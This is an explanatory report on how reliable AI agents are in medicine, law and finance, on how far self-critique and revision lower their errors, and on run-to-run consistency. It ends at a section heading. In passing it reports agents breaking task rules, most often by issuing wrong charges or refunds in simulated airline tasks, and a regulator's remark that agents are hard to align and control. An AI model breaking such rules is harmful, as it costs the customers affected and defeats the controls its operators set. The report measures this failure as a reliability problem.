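# How reliable AI agents are in medicine, law and finance, and how far checking their own work can help

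## Agents, self-critique and reliability

AI agents are systems that use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task over several steps. Lawyers use them to draft court filings, doctors to answer clinical questions, and investors to analyse company accounts. In the US state of Utah, an agent proposes prescription renewals. Developers often build agents to criticise and revise their own work before a person sees it. This is cheap to run, but the critique comes from the same model that made the mistake. Whether self-critique lowers the error rate depends a good deal on the task.

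### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It answers a question piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of all the text before it. On its own, the model doesn't look anything up. If it gives the dose of a drug or the outcome of a court case, it is relying on patterns learned in training, and readers can't tell from the fluency of the answer whether it is correct.

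A model becomes part of an agent when developers put it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes three steps that repeat: the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) teach their students that an agent is an LLM plus a harness, which is the ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and feeds the results back to the model.

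Suppose an analyst wants to know how much of a company's debt falls due next year. The model generates a search request. The harness sends it to a database of company filings and returns the report to the model, which then generates the next action, perhaps adding four lines of a table. Unlike the base model (the language model without the agent's tools, reviewers and revision steps), the agent can use a report published after the model's training ended. But the agent can also go wrong in more places. If it opens last year's report by mistake, every later step uses the wrong numbers.

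Autonomy means how much an agent may do before a person approves or reviews it. The people who deploy the agent decide this, so one bank's agent might draft a payment for a clerk to approve while another's, using the same model, sends the money. British regulators asked financial firms about such arrangements for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had agents in use, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). About 46% let agents carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% let agents start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

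### The self-critique loop

In the usual self-critique loop, a single model drafts an answer, looks for faults in it when given a second prompt, and uses that critique to rewrite the draft when given a third. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the model finds no faults.

Suppose a drug's label sets the dose at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a child who weighs 20 kg should get 300 mg. If a model starts from the correct 15 mg but misplaces a decimal point and gets 30 mg, it has a good chance of catching the error by redoing the multiplication. But if it learned a figure of 25 mg per kilogram in training, its draft will give 500 mg, which is two-thirds too much. Redoing the multiplication will give 500 mg again, and the model will approve the answer. Further rounds of the same check would probably not help, but checking the label would reveal the error.

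Looking at the label is an example of outside feedback, which is information the model did not generate itself. Other examples are a database lookup, a calculation by a separate program, a test result and a pharmacist's judgment. Self-critique is a model's review of its own answer without new outside information, and researchers call revision based on such a review intrinsic self-correction. If an agent has access to a drug database but only rereads its draft, its review is still self-critique.

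Researchers have not always distinguished self-correction with outside feedback from self-correction without it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, point out that a gain made with outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. Some of the gains in earlier papers depended on giving the model the correct answers, or at least telling it when an answer was wrong. In real use, nobody has that information, because the agent is being used to find the answer.

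Much of the research up to about 2024 suggested that finding errors was harder for models than fixing them. In Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University, who surveyed the literature with colleagues, calls error detection the bottleneck. The successes his team examined often involved tasks where a wrong answer was easy to spot. Others began with a prompt so poor that the first answer was easy to improve. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona and his colleagues tested six models on translation, text generation and mathematical reasoning, and found that all six favoured their own output. The bias grew with each round of revision, and the wording often improved while the substance did not. Larger models showed less bias, so the result may apply less to the models of late 2026.

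*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares how models and people revise under matched conditions. On questions with a definite answer, a model that revises without new information behaves much as if it were generating the answer again from scratch. If that is right, a round of self-critique may produce a better or worse answer, but it adds nothing that would make the new answer more likely to be correct. The step at which revision fails also varies with the task and the model, which complicates the idea that there is a single bottleneck.

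Missing knowledge limits self-critique more firmly. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, calls the main problem circularity and concludes that internal feedback cannot identify information the model lacks. This limit depends little on how good the model is. A stronger model will get fewer drug doses wrong in its first draft, but rereading the draft will not help it find more of the errors that remain.

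### Accuracy and reliability

Most published tests report accuracy, the share of questions an agent answers correctly. A hospital or a bank needs to know more than that. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. They write that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in the wording of a prompt and often misstate their confidence.

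Two agents with the same average accuracy can need different safeguards. In a hypothetical example, both get 95 of 100 dosing questions right. The first fails on the same five questions every time, all about patients with kidney disease, while the second has about a one in twenty chance of failing on any question. A hospital that knew about the first agent's weakness could send patients with kidney disease to a pharmacist and let the agent handle the rest. It couldn't do this with the second agent, but running that agent twice and comparing the answers would expose many of its mistakes, whereas the first agent would repeat the same ones. Besides accuracy, reliability in use therefore depends on whether an agent gives the same result when it runs again, whether its stated confidence matches its record, and whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

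Assurance is evidence that a system's errors stay below a stated level. This evidence has to come both from tests before anyone uses the system and from monitoring afterwards, because patients, markets and models change. Firms seem to find writing policies easier than monitoring. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the British survey in full had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

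### Tasks with and without a mechanical check

Agents do best in software because, according to Reid and colleagues, a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. During training, tests give the model a signal to learn from. When the finished agent is at work, they provide outside feedback with almost no effort, so it can try something, see it fail and try again. Mathematics has a similar tool in the proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. AI made remarkable progress in both fields in 2026. In mathematics, it settled problems that had been open for decades, in some cases with proofs that passed such a checker.

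Reid and colleagues think law is one of the areas where agents struggle most, because verifying the output takes a qualified practitioner. Much of medicine and finance has the same difficulty. No program can reliably check whether a diagnosis or a valuation is correct. A doctor or an analyst has to judge it, which is slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree. Errors also tend to do more harm. A programmer who finds a bug can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but an overdose, a missed court deadline or a payment to a fraudster is much harder to reverse. A wrong diagnosis may also go unnoticed for months, during which the agent could make the same mistake with many other patients.

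How easy an answer is to check seems to matter even when a model has no tools and must do the checking itself. Stav and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on several kinds of task, including SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that make a long formula true. The values are hard to find but easy to check by putting them into the formula and going through it clause by clause. On these puzzles, revision removed about 66% of the initial errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the items. On the reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%.

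Revision can help a model on one task and not on another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved 75.6% of the logic puzzles at the first attempt and 93.6% after revision, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, revision changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy went from 35% to 34.5%.

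Self-critique can help with more than logic puzzles. Pooled over the five models, revision improved the results on every benchmark in the study. The strongest model tested, a version of Gemini Pro, gained less than the weaker ones on the reasoning questions, perhaps because it had fewer errors left to fix. Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how checkable each type of reasoning question was. The ratings correlated with the average gain at 0.65, where 1 would mean the same rank order. On questions that called for little reasoning and offered little to check, such as recommending a film, revision barely improved the answers or made them worse. Stav and colleagues treat the ratings as indicative only, and recommending a film is very different from working with a patient's notes, but the pattern is what one would expect from the dosing example.

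This distinction is between tasks, not fields. Mathematics, software, medicine, law and finance each include tasks of both kinds.

| Field | A program can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Is the dose within the label's range for this weight? | Should this patient take the drug at all? |
| Law | Does the cited case exist? | Does the case support the argument? |
| Finance | Do assets equal liabilities plus equity? | Is the profit forecast reasonable? |
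| Software | Does the program pass its tests? | Is it the program the customer needed? |
| Mathematics | Does the formal proof pass the checker? | Does the formal statement capture the original question? |

The mechanical checks in the middle column are worth having because they can often prove an answer wrong, although in medicine, law and finance they can seldom prove that an answer is right. For example, lawyers have filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, which a database search would have exposed. But the same search would not flag a real case that is irrelevant to the argument. Similarly, a balance sheet can balance despite an equal error on both sides.

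### Agents in the three sectors in late 2026

Agents have improved quickly since late 2024, especially in software. Medicine, law and finance all now use AI heavily, though most surveys count AI tools of any kind, not just agents. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of its 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions (Harvard Medical School, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*). Over 80% of the 1,692 doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. In a November survey, more than half of US physicians said they use it daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). In law, the figures depend heavily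 on the question asked. *Scaling up*, by LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, puts adoption among British legal professionals at 94%, while *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports that little more than half of that group regularly use AI at work. Full adoption is rarer. Among American firms with at least 20 lawyers, 28% use generative AI throughout several practice areas, up from 11% the year before (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). In finance, about 21% of firms in a global survey have moved past the pilot stage with agents (Burges Salmon, *An eye on AI in financial services*), but *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating adoption claims cautiously because they lack a clear definition. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes agents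 as more sophisticated, but cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard they are to align and control.

Before relying on an agent, a hospital, law firm or bank needs to know what self-critique can fix, what other checks add, and how low a measured error rate must be before the agent may act without a person's approval. Revision corrects some answers and spoils others, and above a certain initial accuracy, the break-even point, it does more harm than good. Other checks, such as a database lookup, a second model or a human reviewer, also make mistakes and take time or money. Utah is already facing the question of when an agent may act without approval, for real prescriptions.

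## Revising an answer without new information

In 2023, language models seemed able to improve their answers by reviewing them. Two methods from that year became especially well known. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, is a standard self-critique loop. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, has an agent that failed at a task write a note about what went wrong, then adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. Both teams reported clear gains. Kim and colleagues also reported gains for a similar method called RCI, which raised accuracy by about 7% on school mathematics and about 15% on common-sense questions.

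### Where the early gains came from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of this success to the design of the tests. In the Reflexion and RCI experiments, revision stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Under the same conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

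Huang and colleagues then withheld the correct answers, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. On CommonSenseQA its accuracy halved to 38.1%, probably because the wrong options in that test are usually somewhat relevant to the question, and asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. GPT-4 kept more of its first answers, but its accuracy on a sample of 200 mathematics problems still fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89%. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy with all three wordings the researchers used to ask for a critique.

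Self-Refine had a different flaw. In one of its tests, a writing task with set requirements, the critique prompt described the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first draft, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but a test of any model can have either flaw.

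In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of a critique comes from external tools. Their method has a model check its answer with a tool, such as a search engine, and revise it. For comparison, they removed the tool and had the model generate the evidence itself. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, revision raised GPT-3.5's average F1 score, which measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer, by 7.7 points with Google search and 2.3 points without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. They also tested whether revision could remove offensive language. With a tool that scores text for toxicity, the share of prompts that led GPT-3.5 to produce a toxic passage fell from 19% to 4%, but when the model scored its own text, the share rose to 22%.

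The tool mattered less when the task was to write short programs that solve mathematics problems. On problems about tables, GPT-3.5 gained 14 points when it could see the result of running its program and 12 points when it couldn't. A model can find a slip in a short program, like the misplaced decimal point in the dosing example, by rereading it. Even on these tasks, self-critique didn't always help. It lowered text-davinci-003's score on GSM8K by 1.8 points, whereas running the programs raised it by 2.1.

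### The break-even point

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many wrong answers revision corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measured the two separately, and later papers build on this distinction.

Let A be the model's initial accuracy. Let f be the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and d the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, so revision adds (1 − A)f to the accuracy. Right answers make up A, so it takes away Ad. The change is

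(1 − A)f − Ad

This is positive when f is greater than A(f + d), or in other words when

A < f / (f + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. Suppose a revision step corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of right ones. The break-even accuracy is then about 88%. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, revision corrects 90 answers and spoils 28, a net gain of 62. If the model gets 950 right, the same step corrects 15 and spoils 38, a net loss of 23.

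According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), revision improves accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than A/(1 − A) times the damage rate, where A is the model's initial accuracy. This multiplier is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. If the model that starts at 95% changes more than one in 19 of its correct answers (about 5.3%) to wrong ones, revision lowers its accuracy even if it corrects every error.

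According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models revising an answer behave roughly as if they were answering the question again from scratch. If they did exactly that, the second answer would be right with probability A whether or not the first one was, so in the formula f would equal A and d would equal 1 − A. The break-even accuracy would then be exactly A, and revision would not change accuracy on average. To gain from self-critique, a model has to be more likely than a fresh attempt to keep a right answer or to correct a wrong one.

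Accuracy before and after revision doesn't show how often a model corrects its wrong answers or spoils its right ones. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. As Reitich points out, it could have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen. Measuring both rates requires recording the answer to every question before and after revision. Even then, a very accurate model makes so few errors that a small test gives only a rough idea of how often it corrects them.

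Reitich also stresses that the rates describe a particular revision step, with a particular prompt, on a particular mix of tasks, rather than the model in general. When Reitich changed the mix of simple and deeply nested arithmetic problems, rates pooled over the old mix could give poor predictions, and separate rates for each level of nesting did better on average. Figures from school mathematics therefore can't be used for diagnosis or company accounts, where researchers have taken separate measurements.

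### Repeated revision

Many agents revise more than once. If the two rates stay the same, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even point, f/(f + d), where corrections and damage cancel out, however good the first answers were. Each round changes accuracy from A to A(1 − d) + (1 − A)f, which multiplies its distance from the break-even point by 1 − f − d. With the rates from the example, the multiplier is 0.66 and the break-even point is about 88%. A model that starts at 70% goes to 76.2%, 80.3% and 83%, while one that starts at 95% goes to 92.7%, 91.2% and 90.2%.

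Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They used the rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. Changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

In practice, the recovery and damage rates may well change from round to round. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Half are slips, and each round of review corrects 60% of the slips that remain. The other half come from missing knowledge, and review corrects none of them. The first round corrects 30 of the 100 errors. The second starts with 70 errors, 20 of them slips, and corrects 12, so the recovery rate drops from 30% to 17%. The damage rate can fall for a similar reason, if the right answers that are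 most easily overturned are lost in the early rounds. The prompt also matters. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again, whereas an agent's prompt may include all its earlier drafts and critiques, which makes each round a slightly different task.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) examines when a model should stop revising. Three models' output improved with each round, but by less each time, while the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Stopping at an optimised threshold worked better than using the usual fixed number of rounds. Shrinking gains alone don't show that the rates have changed, because constant rates also produce shrinking gains.

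### Twenty-nine models on three benchmarks

The largest set of counts comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions from GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage of text) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a claim about causes). For six combinations of model and benchmark, Zhang gives the number of answers that revision corrected, made wrong or left unchanged. The break-even points in the table follow from those counts.

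| Model | Benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
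| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

The first two rows show why the damage rate matters. Llama-3.1-70B was better than Olmo-3.1-32B at repairing errors, but it started above its break-even point, so it spoiled more answers (159) than it corrected (122). Olmo corrected only 96 but spoiled 40. If these rates stayed constant, a second round would lower Llama's accuracy to about 87.5% and raise Olmo's to about 88.9%, putting Olmo ahead even though it started behind.

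Across all 82 combinations, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were below one percentage point, but a few were very large. The accuracy of Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion parameters, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%.

Llama-3.1-8B's large gain is somewhat suspect. Its initial accuracy on school mathematics was only 17.4%, while Llama-2, an older model from the same family, scored 62% on a sample of the same problems in tests by Huang and colleagues. Llama-2 was larger, but a gap this wide suggests that something in the set-up held back the first answers, perhaps a tight limit on their length. If so, part of the gain may come from a second chance to finish the calculation, and the objection to Self-Refine would apply here too.

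The wording of the request also changes the balance between corrections and new errors. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same initial answers on BoolQ. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was neutral. Average accuracy fell under all five, and least under the neutral one. Models changed more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, when the instruction urged them more forcefully to switch, but the changes from right to wrong increased faster.

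One way to avoid this problem is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise an answer, based on the answer itself and signs of the model's confidence in it. On BoolQ, revising every answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. Selective revision failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, because the classifier rejected revisions that would have raised accuracy by nearly 28 points. Even when Zhang's procedure chose whether to revise always, never or selectively for each combination, the results were worse than the initial answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

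Zhang acknowledges that the study includes no commercial frontier models and that the prompts and length limits differed between combinations. Complete records of both answers survive for only two of the GSM8K results, and Zhang calls the results for selective revision exploratory. Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly on GSM8K in the main results, to 36.1%, but fell from about 35.5% to 8.3% in a separate run whose scoring Zhang could not match to the main one. These limits make the measured rates less certain than their reported precision implies, but they don't affect the break-even rule, which is arithmetic.

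### Evidence in favour of self-critique

Stav and colleagues found pooled gains on every benchmark, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' findings. Stav and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks and three word games. Scores rose in 31 of 35 cases and fell in 4, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 35.3% to 47% on open-ended questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, and from 13.5% to 20% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge. The models received no hint about which answers were wrong.

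The break-even rule explains much of the difference. On the logic puzzles, where the gains were largest, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected about 68% of its wrong answers and changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Those rates give a break-even accuracy of about 99%, well above its starting accuracy of 78.6%. Checking each clause of the formula helps the model keep right answers as well as find wrong ones.

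On expert questions, models often change right answers to wrong ones when they revise. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected about 16% of its errors but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its break-even accuracy, below which revising helps, was about 37%. It started below that, at 34.2%, and gained 1.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 11% on the same exam, corrected about 12% of its errors and lost 77% of its right answers, which is close to the result expected from answering every question again. Its accuracy rose to 13.5%, but that is not evidence that it could recognise its mistakes. An agent that started at 90% accuracy would become much less accurate if it lost right answers at either model's rate.

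The word games have no single right answer, so a second look may work more like a second opinion. With one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a 0-to-1 scale. But in Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. A model that changes nearly every answer isn't really checking them, and a developer can notice this without knowing the correct answers.

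In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 correction methods and also found gains. Self-Refine improved average accuracy on all six benchmarks on which they tried it, including a rise from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. Guessing would have scored 25% if the questions kept their usual four options, so the first answers may have been unusually poor. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without its tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. Huang and colleagues' title seems too sweeping even for models without outside help, but the gains depend heavily on the method and the model's initial accuracy.

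### Whether stronger models escape the limit

When a model's first answers are more accurate, revision has fewer errors to correct and more right answers it could change to wrong ones. At an initial accuracy of 99%, revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than 99 times the damage rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). If a new model makes half as many errors as the old one and corrects the same share of them, its damage rate must also fall by about half, or revision will correct fewer errors than before for each one it introduces.

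The recovery rate might also fall as models improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which got 94% right, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5, which got about 66% right, corrected 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku, which got about 70% right, corrected 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it. Over three rounds, DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors. At a constant 16.7% per round it would have corrected about 42%, so the errors left after the first round do seem harder for it to correct.

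The idea is plausible, but 30 errors is a very small sample. DeepSeek's result is compatible with recovery rates from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that can't identify what went wrong may also misclassify it. Stav and colleagues' figures give the idea mixed support. Gemini 3 Pro Preview recovered about 9% of its errors on the open-ended reasoning questions, a smaller share than any weaker model. On the multiple-choice questions it recovered 25%, more than three of the other four models, and on the logic puzzles it recovered every error.

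The damage rate may improve more reliably. Gemini 3 Pro Preview spoiled only about 0.5% of its right answers on the open-ended questions. This put its break-even accuracy at about 95%, above its starting accuracy of 80.9%, so revision still helped a little. A strong model can therefore gain from revision even if it is poor at repairing its remaining errors, as long as it rarely spoils its right answers.

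Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they generate long working before they answer and often go back over earlier steps, so a separate round of self-critique is added to any checking they have already done. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its initial accuracy under most methods while taking more time. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially got 1,220 of 1,319 mathematics problems right. Revision corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, leaving 1,216 right. However, many of its answers hit a length limit before the working was complete. The reasoning models in the table gained a good deal from revision, but they started well below their break-even points, so there were still errors for a second pass to fix.

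Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Zhang describes two methods that use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. SCoRe trains correction over several turns, and S²R rewards both the final result and the steps of checking and correcting. This training can raise the recovery rate and lower the damage rate, so it can move the break-even point. It still requires outside information, but at an earlier stage, because developers need to know which answers are right during training. That is easier to establish in mathematics and software than in medicine or law.

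### Finding an error and acting on it

A model sometimes misses an error that it could find if the error appeared elsewhere. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own working. In the cases where the model carried on without correcting the step, they asked it to audit its reasoning. In other runs, they presented the identical false claim as if it came from a user, a calculator or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of 30 planted arithmetic errors in its own working, but 26 of 30 when they appeared as a stored memory.

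Repeating the claim within the model's own working had little effect, as did warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to respond to messages from others but gives them little practice at disputing their own working.

The relabelling barely changed the share of correct final answers, because the models had often recalculated the right result without mentioning the mistake. It helps a doctor or an auditor reading the output see errors, but it hardly makes the agent more accurate. The researchers also knew which claim was false. A developer who doesn't know would have to relabel every claim, and a model that readily disputes outside claims may also dispute some true ones. The effect is smaller for models that already flag their errors. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 caught all of the errors under every label.

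Even good feedback doesn't always lead to a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, a second model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, still scored below the level it should have reached if it had used all the feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models ended 15 to 25% below that target. A third model classified the errors that the two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the version and the benchmark, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels.

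On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. The researchers could not explain this by the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Blocking answers that had already failed helped, but some errors still went uncorrected. The experiment could not turn correct answers into wrong ones, because the models revised only wrong answers. It shows that the recovery rate can stay well below 100% even when models are told which answers are wrong.

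Newer models still differ widely in how well they use feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use tools while obeying a complicated set of constraints, and gives them detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its failures. Every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's older o3 corrected 18.6%. Longer reasoning raised the correction rate for some models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but lowered it for some others, perhaps because they used the extra reasoning to build on a mistaken approach.

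Simple feedback can work very well when the model is good at using tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links they cite work. With GPT-5.1, only 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead, and Claude and Gemini did equally well. The smaller GPT-5-nano ran the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had just flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links were still dead.

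## How consistent agents are from one run to the next

A hospital that tests an agent once on each question learns how accurate it is, but not whether it would get the same questions right a second time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by having agents attempt each task five times. They first published the study in February 2026 and have since added newer models and corrected some of their methods.

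### The Princeton study

The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrive in a new format or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is how well its stated confidence predicts its success, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. Twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, cover these dimensions. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers keep safety separate because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

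The study uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline, where it talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Nearly half of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the researchers kept only the other 26.

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

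One of the metrics, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or never, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An earlier version of the formula gave every mixed result a zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

The table uses corrected figures from Princeton. The τ-bench figures come from the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures for GPT-5.5 come from the page *Benchmark*.

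| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024), τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy across both benchmarks rises from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while average reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.84. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

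Part of this gap comes from how the study measures consistency. An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, so Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA even though its accuracy is only 12.9%. As an agent gets better at tasks it used to fail, its results on them usually become mixed before they become good. But GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 is still poor. With five runs per task, it implies that the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 42% to 63% of the tasks.

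Agents also vary in how they reach a result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents repeating a task mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a score of 0.87), but varied more in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). If the tool makes payments, those details include the amount and the account number.

Agents do better on robustness. Most cope well with failed tools and changed data formats, though some lose accuracy when a user rephrases a request. Recent models also break fewer rules, but GPT-5.5 still broke at least one in about 6% of the airline tasks. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

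### Success at least once and success every time

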